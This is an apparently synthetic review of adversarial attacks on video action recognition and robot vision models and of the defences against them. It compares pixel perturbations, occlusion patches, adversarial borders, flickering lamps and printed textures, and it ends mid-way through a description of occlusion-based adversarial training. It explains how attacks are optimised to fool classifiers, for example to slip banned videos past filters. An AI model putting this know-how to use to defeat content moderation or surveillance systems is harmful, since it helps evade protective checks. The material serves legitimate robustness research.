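# Do adversarial defences work against attacks they were not trained on? Lp-bounded and physically realisable attacks on video

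## Two kinds of attack on video and what each lets the attacker change

A video action recognition model takes a short clip as a stack of frames and labels the action it shows, choosing from a fixed list. These models are used in content moderation, sports analytics, medical video analysis and recommendation systems. Like other neural networks, they fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make the model answer wrongly, often through changes a viewer would hardly notice. An attacker might want to get a banned video past a filter or make a surveillance system mistake one action for another.

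Video classifiers are still vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In *VCR-Bench*, Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) ran a set of attacks against 19 video classifiers on 100 clips from Kinetics-400, a standard collection of action videos. For 15 of the 19 models, the attacks on average made more than 60% of the correct predictions wrong. The most accurate model, UniFormerV2, classified 86.7% of the clean clips correctly, but its robust accuracy, the share of all inputs classified correctly under attack, was 27.0%. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct predictions that the attack makes wrong. For UniFormerV2 it was 68.9%, which left 31.1% of the original 86.7% correct, or 27.0% of all clips. When researchers test several attacks, they also report union accuracy, which counts an input only if the model classifies it correctly both when clean and under every attack. Union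 accuracy can never exceed the lowest of the accuracies measured separately on clean and attacked inputs.

The best-known defence is to train the model on attacked inputs, usually from one family of attacks, such as tiny changes to every pixel. An attacker may use a different kind of attack, such as a printed patch. An attack used in training is called known, and one that the model meets only at test time is called unforeseen. How much protection carries over from known to unforeseen attacks is an open question for images and more so for video, where *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still describes research on defences as limited. Lo and Patel (2020) report one of the few direct tests in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*. They sort four attacks into two groups, "Lp-bounded" and "physically realizable", and train on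 one attack from each group. What such a test can show depends on exactly what each attack lets the attacker change.

### What an attacker wants, knows and may do

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker by its goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Lo and Patel use only untargeted attacks because they consider them harder to resist.

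Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters. A black-box attacker does not, and can at most query the model, or train a substitute, attack that, and hope the result transfers. Grey-box access is anything in between, so the term is vague unless the missing knowledge is specified. In one of Lo and Patel's experiments, the attacker has the whole network and lacks only the knowledge of which of its internal branches will process the clip. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a no-box level, for an attacker with neither knowledge of the model nor direct access to it. Most defence papers assume white-box access because it permits the strongest attacks and because a defence that depends on keeping its own algorithm secret is unreliable.

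An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence and with the aim of beating it. White-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive, because an attacker who knows every parameter can still run a stock attack with default settings. That attack may fail because of problems the attacker could have fixed with a little thought about the defence. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". This mistake is easier to make with video, because many video defences clean or shuffle the frames before classification. In a non-adaptive run of VCR-Bench, the attack targets the classifier alone, and the cleaning step is applied only in the final test. Plinskiy and colleagues warn that such runs can overstate robustness.

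The attacker's capabilities matter most for whether a defence works against attacks it was not trained on. An attack family, or threat model in the narrow sense, is the set $\mathcal S$ of changes $\delta$ that an attacker may make to an input.

### Attacking and training with the same formula

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made popular. Let $x$ be the clean input, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attack starts in the neighbourhood of $x$ and repeats

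$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value in the input would raise the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and discards the gradient's size, so each value moves up or down by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then moves the result to the nearest point in the allowed set.

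Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is the defence, which chooses parameters that keep the average loss over the data $\mathcal D$ low under this attack. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and the model trains on the examples PGD returns, which are recomputed as the parameters change. If the true inner maximum is small for an input, no change in $\mathcal S$ can fool the model on that input, but the formula gives no guarantee for changes outside $\mathcal S$.

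Mądry and colleagues call PGD a "universal" adversary, but the term covers only methods of searching within a fixed set of changes (in their experiments, small changes to every pixel). They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the runs ended in different places but at almost the same loss. This led them to conjecture that no other attack using only gradients would do much better within that set. A patch lies outside the set, however the attacker searches for it.

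Carlini and colleagues accept that a model robust to small bounded changes is not necessarily robust to realistic attacks, but they say that a model that is not robust to small changes will almost certainly not be robust in more realistic settings either. The second claim looks doubtful for stickers, because Lo and Patel point to an image defence, trained on simulated stickers, that improves robustness to physical attacks but fails against small bounded changes.

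### When the attack fails for the wrong reason

Because PGD follows gradients, a model with useless gradients will look robust under PGD even if harmful inputs surround the original, a problem called gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines it geometrically, as a gradient at an input that gives little or no guidance towards the closest inputs that would fool the model. The cause is often a processing step that has no derivative, randomness that makes the gradient of any one run misleading, or a computation so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes on the way back. Masking does not shrink the set of harmful inputs, so an attack that uses a different loss function, or replaces the step that has no derivative with a smooth approximation, may still find them.

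*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which are unhelpful to an attacker. The paper's attacks broke six of these defences completely and one partly, using only changes that each defence claimed to withstand.

They also listed five warning signs:

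- a one-step attack beats an iterative one;
- a black-box attack beats a white-box one;
- an attack with no bound at all still fails on some inputs;
- random sampling finds harmful inputs where gradients do not;
- a larger budget does not help the attacker.

Lo and Patel report checking their own defence for four of the five signs, all but the random sampling, and conclude that obfuscated gradients do not explain its robustness. That conclusion is too strong, because passing the checks only somewhat reduces the suspicion of obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues had already cautioned that the signs may not catch every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, later showed by counterexample that the list is not a sufficient test.

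### Four sets of allowed changes

The Lp-bounded families limit $\delta$ by a norm, a measure of its overall size:

$$\max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \quad (L_\infty), \qquad \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon \quad (L_2), \qquad \#\{\text{changed pixels}\} \le k \quad (L_0).$$

An L∞ limit allows every value to change, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. An L2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can spread it thinly or concentrate it in a few places. An L0 limit, which is not strictly a norm, caps how many pixels change but not how much each one changes.

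A masked set is defined by a fixed mask $m$ that is 1 inside some region and 0 elsewhere. The attacker can change pixels inside the region to any colour but cannot change anything outside it. The L0 set with limit $k$ is the union of all masked sets whose region has at most $k$ pixels, so an L0 attacker also chooses the mask.

Lo and Patel run four attacks on video, and all four use PGD as the search method. They differ only in the set:

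- **PGD** in its plain form (the name does double duty) changes every value in the clip within an L∞ limit.
- **ROA**, the rectangular occlusion attack, confines the change to one rectangle in each frame and lifts the limit on its pixel values. It began as an attack on single images.
- **AF**, adversarial framing, does the same on the border of each frame.
- **SPA**, the salt-and-pepper attack, is Lo and Patel's own design. It picks a fixed number of scattered pixels at random in each frame and gives the attacker free choice of their colours.

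The study uses two Lp-bounded attacks, PGD and SPA, and two physically realisable attacks, ROA and AF. It treats PGD and ROA as known attacks and SPA and AF as unforeseen ones.

### The budgets on a real clip

The clips come from UCF-101 (13,320 videos in 101 action classes) and HMDB-51 (6,766 videos in 51 classes), two standard collections for action recognition. Lo and Patel take 40 evenly spaced frames from each video and shrink them to 112 × 112 pixels. With three colour channels, each clip has 40 × 112 × 112 × 3 = 1,505,280 values between 0 and 1. Their target models are 3D convolutional networks, whose filters span several frames.

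The settings in the table are Lo and Patel's. The percentages and L2 lengths are arithmetic on those settings, not figures that they report.

| Attack | Group and role | Where a frame may change | Share of the frame | Limit per value | Greatest L2 length over the clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Lp-bounded, known | everywhere | 100% | 4/255 | about 19 |
| ROA | physically realisable, known | a 30 × 30 rectangle | 7.2% | none | about 329 |
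| AF | physically realisable, unforeseen | a border 10 pixels wide | 32.5% | none | about 700 |
| SPA | Lp-bounded, unforeseen | 100 scattered pixels | 0.8% | none | about 110 |

The PGD length is the square root of 1,505,280, about 1,227, times 4/255. The ROA rectangle has 900 pixels, so the attacker can change 108,000 values across three colours and 40 frames, and the length is the square root of that, about 329. The AF and SPA figures use the same calculation as ROA, with 4,080 and 100 pixels a frame. The lengths for these three masked attacks are maximums. A value can move by a full 1 only if it starts at 0 or 1, and a mid-grey value can move by at most half as much, so the lengths are shorter on ordinary footage.

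AF covers almost a third of the picture, far more than its name suggests. PGD's limit of 4/255 is modest by current standards, at half of what VCR-Bench uses for its white-box attacks. Lo and Patel also use few steps. Their default is five for every attack, while VCR-Bench uses 20 and Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, depending on how many the search needed to converge. An attack that starts from the clean clip can reach the edge of the allowed range in five steps only if each step covers at least a fifth of that range, which is 0.8/255 for PGD and 0.2 for a masked attack that has to turn black into white. Lo and Patel varied the step count in a separate test, but their main results use five steps, and robust accuracy under a short search is an upper estimate of robust accuracy under a long one.

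A defender cannot avoid the problem by training on a single L2 or L∞ ball large enough to contain all four attacks. Turning a clip uniform mid-grey changes each value by at most 0.5, so the L2 length of the change is at most 0.5 × 1,227, or about 613. An L2 ball of radius 700, which is wide enough for every AF attack, therefore contains blank clips that no model can classify correctly, because they have no action left to recognise. An L∞ ball fails even for a single pixel that flips from black to white, because covering that change requires $\varepsilon = 1$, which permits any change to the clip. The defender has to include each attack family in training separately or rely on carry-over.

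### Does the norm really divide them?

A norm limits the attacks in both groups, although the groups' names suggest that it limits only the Lp-bounded ones. ROA changes at most 900 pixels in a frame and AF at most 4,080, so both are L0-bounded in the same sense as SPA, which changes at most 100. An L0 attacker allowed 900 pixels a frame could reproduce any ROA rectangle and any SPA pattern.

PGD and SPA allow largely different changes. SPA can change a pixel value by about 64 times as much as PGD can, but PGD can change about 125 times as many pixels. The only changes both allow alter at most 100 pixels a frame by at most 4/255, which would be a weak attack by either standard.

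*Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (Żołna, Zając et al., 2018), which introduced AF, divides attacks differently. It contrasts "fully-affecting" attacks, which change most pixels slightly under an L2 or L∞ limit, with "partially-affecting" attacks, which usually have an L0 limit and cover a small part of the image with a patch or a single pixel. This division groups SPA with ROA and leaves PGD by itself.

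ROA and AF differ from SPA in that the pixels they change are contiguous and could be printed. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), who introduced ROA in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, describe it as similar to an L0 attack, with an added contiguity constraint that reflects common physical limits. A rectangle can be a sticker in the scene, but a hundred isolated dots that move to new places in every frame cannot be a physical object.

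Even by this test, AF fits its group poorly. Żołna and colleagues considered people who upload forbidden videos and want to get past a website's filter, and they add the border around finished footage without changing the scene. To get the same effect while filming, an attacker would need something that stays at the edge of the picture as the camera moves, such as a printed frame mounted in front of the lens. That is possible, but very different from altering the object being filmed.

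Their attack was also more constrained than the version that Lo and Patel test. It used the same border for every frame of every video and added it outside the picture. On UCF-101, a border four pixels wide cut an undefended network's accuracy from 86.0% to 2.1%. A black border of the same width left accuracy at 84.6% and random noise left it at 79.7%, so the optimised pattern caused the damage. Lo and Patel compute a new border for each clip, partly because this makes the attack stronger, and place it over the outer ten pixels of the frame.

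The group names are still convenient, and the video literature uses them. But PGD and SPA use different norms, so if a defence trained on PGD also helps against SPA, a shared norm cannot be the explanation.

### What the simulation leaves out

A physical attack takes place in the scene, and a camera records it. A physically realisable attack is a digital simulation of such a change: someone pastes the sticker into the image file. Wu and colleagues chose the longer name to mark that difference, and said openly that they were ignoring viewpoint and printability. (They then use the two terms interchangeably, which has not helped later readers.)

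Attackers have much less control in real scenes. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) lists the main obstacles: printers lose fine detail, lighting changes, lenses and sensors differ, clothes fold as bodies move, and people turn away from the camera or walk behind things.

On video there is a further gap, and it is a wide one. Lo and Patel place the ROA rectangle at a random position in each frame and then optimise its contents over the whole clip, with a separate pattern for every frame. A printed sticker has one pattern and moves with the object it is stuck to. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Across Viewpoints and Time*, who study printed textures and also tested them in real recordings, write the constraint down. With $x_t$ for the clean frame at time $t$, the attacked frame is

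$$\tilde x_t = (1 - M_t)\odot x_t + M_t \odot \mathcal W_{H_t}(\delta).$$

Here $H_t$ is a homography, the mapping that projects a flat surface into the picture with the right position, size, slant and perspective. $\mathcal W_{H_t}(\delta)$ is the texture after that projection, and $M_t$ marks which of its pixels remain visible when a hand or arm covers some of them. The homography and the mask change from frame to frame, and the attacker controls neither after putting the texture in place. The texture $\delta$ has no time index because the same texture is used for the whole clip. In the setting of Xia and colleagues, it also has to work across many different videos.

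A 30 × 30 colour sticker has 2,700 values the attacker can choose, while ROA on a 40-frame clip has 108,000, forty times as many. The simulated attacker can tailor each frame's patch to what is happening at that moment and can use flicker that a printed sticker could not produce.

Wu and colleagues call their simulated attacker on images somewhat stronger than a physical one, and so treat their results as a lower bound on robustness to physical attacks. This holds as long as the simulated attacker can make every change a real sticker can. An attacker who can put the rectangle anywhere can reproduce any sticker whose image fits inside it, however the light falls on the sticker. Lo and Patel save computation by not letting the attacker choose the position. Their attack places a 30 × 30 rectangle at random in each 112 × 112 frame, in one of 83 × 83 = 6,889 positions, so it presumably often covers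 background that has little to do with the action. A patch worn on the chest stays on the part of the picture that matters throughout the video, so a defence that passes their test may do worse against a real patch.

So their ROA gives the attacker more freedom over the pattern than a real sticker would, but less over its placement, and robust accuracy under ROA is neither an upper nor a lower bound on robustness to a real sticker. Some physical attacks fall outside all four sets. Nguyen and colleagues' examples include a flickering LED that misleads action recognition. The LED changes pixels wherever its light falls, so the changes are not confined to a fixed region and may exceed 4/255.

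## Attacks filmed by a real camera: coloured light and printed textures

When Nguyen and colleagues surveyed physical attacks on surveillance systems in 2023, they knew of only one against action recognition, which uses a flickering coloured lamp. Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, developed the attack on video files and then tried it in a room with a camera running. (The survey's count may have been one short, since Xia and colleagues cite another physical attack on video from 2022.)

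### One colour shift per frame

With $x_t$ for the clean frame at time $t$, the attacked frame is

$$\hat x_t = x_t + \delta_t, \qquad \delta_t \in \mathbb R^3.$$

Each of the three numbers in $\delta_t$ shifts one colour channel (red, green or blue) by the same amount at every pixel in the frame. The picture keeps its detail, but its tint and brightness change over time. The main target was I3D, a 3D convolutional network that takes 90 frames as input, so the attacker chooses 270 numbers. For the same attack on the 40-frame clips that Lo and Patel use, the attacker would choose 120 numbers, compared with about 1.5 million for PGD.

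Pony and colleagues describe a pattern by its thickness, the average size of the shift, and its roughness, the average change from one frame to the next. Both are percentages of the full range from black to white. A pattern made for one clip can be very faint. On hundreds of clips from Kinetics-400, such patterns fooled I3D every time with an average thickness of 1.0%. They fooled R(2+1)D, a 3D network that reads 16 frames, 93.0% of the time with an average thickness of 2.4%. Both success rates exclude clips the network already got wrong without the attack.

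A single pattern that works on any video has to be much stronger. The table shows how often one universal pattern fooled I3D as the limit on the pattern's largest shift rose. The values in 255ths are calculated from the limits that Pony and colleagues report.

| Largest shift allowed | In 255ths | Universal flicker | Random flicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 13 | 26.2% | 12.2% |
| 10% | about 26 | 58.4% | 23.6% |
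| 15% | about 38 | 78.1% | 34.2% |
| 20% | 51 | 93.0% | 48.0% |

The random flicker jumps between the two extremes of the optimised pattern. At the 20% limit, it fooled I3D almost half the time without any optimisation, so the attack works partly because I3D handles strong flicker poorly.

The size of the shift is also a poor predictor of whether people notice it. For one clip of a juggler, Pony and colleagues made one pattern with as small an average shift as possible and another that was as smooth as possible. The smooth pattern had more than twice the average shift (7.45% against 2.97%), yet they found it less noticeable.

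### The lamp in the room

An attacker using a real lamp does not know on which frame the model will start, so the pattern has to work from any starting point. This requirement cut the universal attack's digital success on I3D from 93.0% to 83.1%, even though the average shift rose from 15.5% to 18.0%. The bulb also takes time to change colour, which rules out the most abrupt patterns, and it can darken the scene only if it was already on.

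Pony and colleagues then had people perform actions under the lamp while I3D classified the live video. In one demonstration, the attacker had filmed the scene beforehand. When the lamp played the pattern, I3D's label for a person ironing changed to "drawing", and it changed back after the pattern stopped. Each change was delayed because I3D classifies the last 90 frames, or 3.6 seconds at the camera's 25 frames a second. The attack worked even though the person's position and clothes differed from the earlier recording. In another demonstration, the attacker knew nothing about the scene or the action, and the pattern had to be strong enough for people to see.

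They published videos of both demonstrations but no success rate, so the videos are evidence that a lamp can fool the model but don't show how often it does. A caption in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues attributes a 93% fooling ratio to the bulb, but that number comes from the digital test, in which the pattern was aligned with the frames.

In *NetFlick*, Chang, Sheybani and colleagues (2023) later used a lamp to attack neural networks that compress video. Their success rates of 83% to 98% against three gesture classifiers that receive the compressed video again come from digital attacks. With the real lamp, they measured only picture quality, which fell by up to 6.5 decibels, and compression, which worsened by a factor of up to 1.6. A table caption names adversarial training as "the defense", but the paper does not specify which attack the training used, so it is unclear what protection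 the classifiers had.

### Why flicker fits neither group

The lamp attack is physical, but the natural way to limit it is with an L∞ bound, as for PGD. It changes the whole frame, so at any strength it falls outside the sets of perturbations allowed for ROA, AF and SPA.

Lo and Patel's PGD training should cover flicker that never shifts colours by more than 4/255, or about 1.6% of the range. The patterns made for single clips on I3D come close to meeting this limit, with an average shift of 1.0%, although their peaks may be higher. The universal patterns are far outside it. Even the weakest one in the table may shift colours by three times the PGD limit.

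A model trained on small changes to every pixel might therefore resist a faint flicker made for one clip but still fail under clearly visible light from a lamp. Training on stickers does not directly prepare a model for either attack, and neither attack creates the kind of suspicious region that some defences search for.

A defender who expects this attack can simply subtract each frame's average colour before classification. This cancels a uniform shift exactly, unless the shift pushes some pixels past black or white. It would work less well in a real room, because a lamp brightens near, pale surfaces more than distant, dark ones. Pony and colleagues don't test any defences, and this one would do little against a patch.

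### One printed texture for many videos

TARA, the attack by Xia and colleagues, uses the rendering equation given earlier to put one printed texture into many videos. The homographies, which fit the texture to the moving surface, and the visibility masks for video $i$ together form its path $\gamma_i$. The attacker looks for the texture that does the most damage on average:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(\theta,\ \tilde X_i(\delta;\gamma_i),\ y_i\big).$$

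Here $\tilde X_i(\delta;\gamma_i)$ is video $i$ with the texture rendered along its path. The maximum is now outside the average, so all $N$ videos share one texture, whereas in the formula for adversarial training it was inside and every clip got its own change. A shared texture can never do more average damage than separate textures optimised for each video, and Xia and colleagues found that optimising for different videos often changes the shared texture in conflicting ways. TARA reduces this conflict by first making the model's internal representations of the attacked videos more alike, then optimising for wrong answers.

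Their benchmark uses 605 clips of first-person kitchen footage from EPIC-KITCHENS-100 and 328 clips of people handling objects from Something-Something V2. For each clip, an annotator picked a flat surface, software tracked it and detected hands in front of it, and reviewers corrected the errors. If the software could not recover a frame's geometry, that frame stayed clean. On EPIC-KITCHENS-100, only about 74% of the sampled frames had a usable projection, so the digital attack often had gaps that a real sticker might not have.

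Xia and colleagues optimised the textures on some of the clips and tested them on the rest. The attacker had full knowledge of each model. On EPIC-KITCHENS-100 the models had to anticipate the next action, and on Something-Something V2 they had to recognise the action shown. The table gives attack success rates on the unseen clips.

| Task | Model | Plain black texture | TARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | V-JEPA2-L | 3.3% | 26.1% |
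| Anticipation | V-JEPA2.1-B | 5.0% | 67.1% |
| Anticipation | AVT-B | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| Anticipation | average | 4.4% | 41.1% |
| Recognition | V-JEPA2-L | 5.6% | 34.7% |
| Recognition | VideoMAE-B | 10.8% | 17.7% |
| Recognition | InternVideo2-dist-L | 2.9% | 25.7% |
| Recognition | average | 6.4% | 26.0% |

The black texture shows how much harm comes from covering part of the picture. Covering causes a small share of the total harm on most models, but more than half on VideoMAE-B, where the optimised pattern adds only about seven points. The anticipation average also depends heavily on one model, V-JEPA2.1-B. Xia and colleagues suggest that its finer-grained features make it more sensitive to local patterns, but they do not test this.

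The same attack works on DiLA, a world model that generates future frames for a given action. World models predict how a scene will develop and can help a robot plan. The attack lowered DiLA's peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the prediction is closer to the real frame, from 17.19 to 12.66 decibels on unseen clips. A black patch lowered it only to 16.51. The attack caused errors well beyond the patch.

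### What movement and printing do to the attack

Movement affects TARA far more than printing does. When Xia and colleagues optimised the texture at a fixed position at the centre of the picture, without the camera paths, average success on unseen EPIC-KITCHENS-100 clips dropped from 41.1% to 6.6%, barely above the black texture. On V-JEPA2.1-B it dropped from 67.1% to 5.7%. An older method, which optimises a patch over many random transformations, averaged 35.7% when given the same paths. Most of TARA's strength therefore comes from modelling how objects move in such footage, and the improvements in its optimisation add comparatively little.

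A further test on V-JEPA2-L varied the footage and the object's path separately. The texture succeeded 40.5% of the time on training clips with their own paths, and 43.2% on new footage with familiar paths. Its success rate fell to 31.5% on training clips with new paths, and to 28.8% when both were new. The attacker apparently doesn't need to see the victim's footage, but does have to guess roughly how the object will move through the picture.

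For the physical test, Xia and colleagues printed the texture, attached it to real objects and filmed people using them. The printed texture fooled V-JEPA2-L in 32.1% of cases for anticipation and 28.2% for recognition. When they pasted the texture digitally into real recordings along the measured paths, the figures were 32.4% and 25.8%. So printing and filming barely weakened the attack once the simulation reproduced the movement accurately.

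The printed test is weak evidence for anything more specific than that. It covers only V-JEPA2-L, and the older method, also printed, reached 28.6% and 23.1%. The paper does not state how many printed recordings these percentages are based on. The anticipation figures would fit 9 successes in 28 for TARA and 8 in 28 for the older method, which would be a difference of one clip.

Xia and colleagues also simulated individual camera effects. Changes in brightness, random noise and JPEG compression made little difference to the attack. Strong blur weakened it, especially for anticipation, by smoothing away the fine detail of the texture. However, blurring every video as a defence would also remove detail that the model needs, and an attacker who expected the blur could optimise a coarser pattern.

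### What a defence has to withstand

A printed texture is in view for most of the clip, so a defence cannot rely on clean frames outnumbering attacked ones. The texture's position and apparent size are also unknown in advance. A disc seen at an angle looks like an ellipse, and a hand may cover part of it. A method designed for upright rectangles of known size may miss such a patch, even if it handles ROA perfectly.

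TARA's attacker controls far fewer values than ROA's. TARA's texture is a disc with a radius of 24, presumably in pixels, so it has about 1,800 pixels, or 5,400 colour values, for all videos together, while ROA has 108,000 for each clip. TARA's success rates of 26% to 41% were achieved under these much tighter limits, so they do not mean that the models would resist ROA equally well.

Training on ROA may not help against TARA either. A video model could learn to discount regions that flicker and jump, because ROA's rectangle moves and changes in every frame. That would not help against a texture that moves smoothly with a cup. Nobody has tested whether models learn this shortcut. A more realistic simulation would keep one pattern for the whole clip and move it along a recorded path. The TARA benchmark allows this because anyone can render a new texture along its recorded paths.

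### Printed patches in front of robots

Many of the newer physical attacks target robots. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the robot's next movements. A wrong movement changes the next camera images, so errors can build up, which cannot happen when a model only labels a clip.

The attacker in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) has powers similar to those in TARA. The attacker may place one patch with any pattern in the robot's view but may not alter the model, its training data, the instruction or the robot's state. The attacker tries to make the robot perform a chosen movement, which is harder than causing an arbitrary error. Other physical attacks use textured objects, projected light or lasers.

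*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) describes a test on a real robot arm controlled by OpenVLA-7B, an openly available model. A printed patch 18 cm square cut the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. The patch stood on a rigid support and roughly faced the camera, so the attack had to withstand much less change in viewpoint than TARA did.

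Simulation can also exaggerate the threat. In *RECLAIM*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) summarise a 2025 patch attack that made robots fail up to 100% of tasks in simulation but had a success rate of just over 43% in real trials. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the drop is much larger than the one Xia and colleagues found between digital and printed textures.

### Defences tried on physical attacks

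For action recognition, the survey by Nguyen and colleagues lists a single defence, which finds noisy patches and fills them in from their surroundings. Its developers tested it only on digital attacks against models that use optical flow, the estimated motion between frames. There appears to be no later test of an action recognition defence on filmed attacks, but the literature is scattered and a search could easily miss one.

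The closest test on ordinary footage comes from object detection. For *PAD* (2024), a defence that locates and removes patches, the researchers printed nine patches and filmed people holding them in five places. They picked 1,100 images in which the attacks worked relatively well, and on these PAD did better than two earlier defences. The test covers printing, lighting and camera angle, but the detector judges each image separately, so we can't tell from it how well the defence would protect a model that combines many frames.

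Most defences for robot control have been tested only in simulation. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, retrain the image-processing part of the model on clean and attacked examples. Zhu and colleagues leave the model unchanged and try several ways of covering or smoothing suspicious regions, keeping those that draw the model's attention away from the patch. In simulation, this raised OpenVLA's success rate under attack from 0% to 52.9%, compared with 68.8% on clean images without the defence. However, their patches stayed at fixed positions in the image, and TARA's results show that testing at a fixed position can be misleading. *CertVLA* (2026) aims for a mathematical guarantee by repeatedly masking the image and checking that the resulting actions agree, which takes a lot of computation.

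One defence has had a trial on a real arm. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, rely on the fact that a patch can deceive the camera but cannot alter the sensors in the robot's joints. From the joint positions they calculate where the robot should appear in the picture. They then check where the model's visual features look like a robot, and measure the mismatch as

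$$D = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k \pi_k\, d_k^2}.$$

The weight $\pi_k$ is high if region $k$ of the image looks like the robot to the model, and the weights sum to 1. The distance from that region to the nearest place the robot occupies, according to the joint sensors, is $d_k$. If the mismatch $D$ is too large, the defence masks the regions that contribute most to it until $D$ falls below a threshold or the defence reaches its masking limit.

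The method uses no attack examples in training, so every attack is unforeseen. The arm had to put a toy duck in a bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack, 5 of 20 under attack, and 16 of 20 under attack with the defence on. This is a large improvement, but it comes from one task and one type of patch. It is also unclear from the paper's main text whether the patch was a printed object or was added digitally to the camera image, so this may not have been a filmed attack.

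In simulation, Wang and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, with patches optimised to keep $D$ low. The patches that escaped detection did about as little harm as random noise. They acknowledge that an attack could still mislead the model about the duck or the bowl without disturbing its view of the robot, which their check would miss. The approach also needs a robot that can measure its own position. A fixed camera filming people has no comparable second source to check the picture against, so an action recognition model cannot use this defence.

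## Defences against small perturbations tested with glasses and stickers

A year before Lo and Patel's study of video, Wu and colleagues asked whether image classifiers that resist small changes to every pixel also resist stickers. They digitally simulated three published attacks: patterned eyeglass frames that fool face recognition, stickers on a stop sign, and the adversarial patch, a single sticker meant to make a classifier label any object as one chosen class.

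The face recognition model was a version of VGGFace, a standard convolutional network. It distinguished ten celebrities in images of 224 × 224 pixels and classified 98.9% of the 470 clean test images correctly. The traffic sign model was much smaller, with three convolutional layers. It sorted images of 32 × 32 pixels into 16 kinds of American road sign, with 98.7% accuracy on 1,148 validation images. The sticker attack used only 40 stop signs, so each sign changes the measured accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

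The glasses and sticker attacks are white-box and untargeted, and each optimises the colours inside a fixed mask. The glasses cover 6.5% of the face image, and the stickers are a few small rectangles spread over the sign.

### What the Lp defences achieved

One of the two defences Wu and colleagues tested was adversarial training with PGD under an L∞ limit of 4 or 8 on the 0–255 colour scale. Training made no progress at a limit of 16, so they also tried a curriculum that starts with a limit of 4 and doubles it repeatedly, up to 32.

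The other was randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an image many times and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $f$ is the original classifier and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Wu and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 1,000 noisy copies of each image. Smoothing works best against changes with a small L2 norm.

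Neither defence did well against the glasses. PGD training with a limit of 8 was the most robust, but its accuracy was under 40% against strong attacks. Its clean accuracy fell from 98.9% to below 70%, a drop of roughly 30 points, though Wu and colleagues put it at about 20%. Curriculum training kept more of the clean accuracy but was far less robust. With smoothing, accuracy fell below 20% even under fairly weak attacks.

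Both defences helped more on stop signs. The table shows the best setting of each method, including DOA, the remedy that Wu and colleagues proposed.

| Model | Clean accuracy, all signs | Stop signs, 10 attack steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.7% | 42.5% | 32.5% | 25% |
| PGD curriculum, limit 16 | 97.0% | 57.5% | 45% | 42.5% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 98.2% | 70% | 64.5% | 62.5% |
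| DOA, exhaustive search | 92.5% | 92% | 92% | 90.5% |
| DOA, gradient-guided search | 95.8% | 85% | 85.5% | 84% |

The Lp defences did learn to resist the kind of changes they were trained on. Against a 20-step L∞ attack with a limit of 4, the face model from the curriculum with limit 16 was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the undefended model. Much of that resistance did not carry over to glasses.

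Whether Lp training helped against adversarial patches depended on the task and the size of the patch, and sometimes it lowered accuracy. When the patch covered 5% of a face image, the undefended model was right 80.7% of the time and the same curriculum model only 48.3%. On traffic signs, with a patch also covering 5% of the image, the undefended model was right 75.9% of the time and the curriculum model 86.9%.

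### Training on the worst rectangle

DOA, short for defence against occlusion attacks, is adversarial training with ROA as the attack. For each training image, it works as follows:

1. Slide a plain grey rectangle across the image, in jumps of five pixels on faces and two on signs, and compute the loss at each position.
2. Keep the position where the loss is highest.
3. Run PGD on the colours inside that rectangle, for between 7 and 50 steps, leaving the rest of the image alone.
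4. Train the model on the result.

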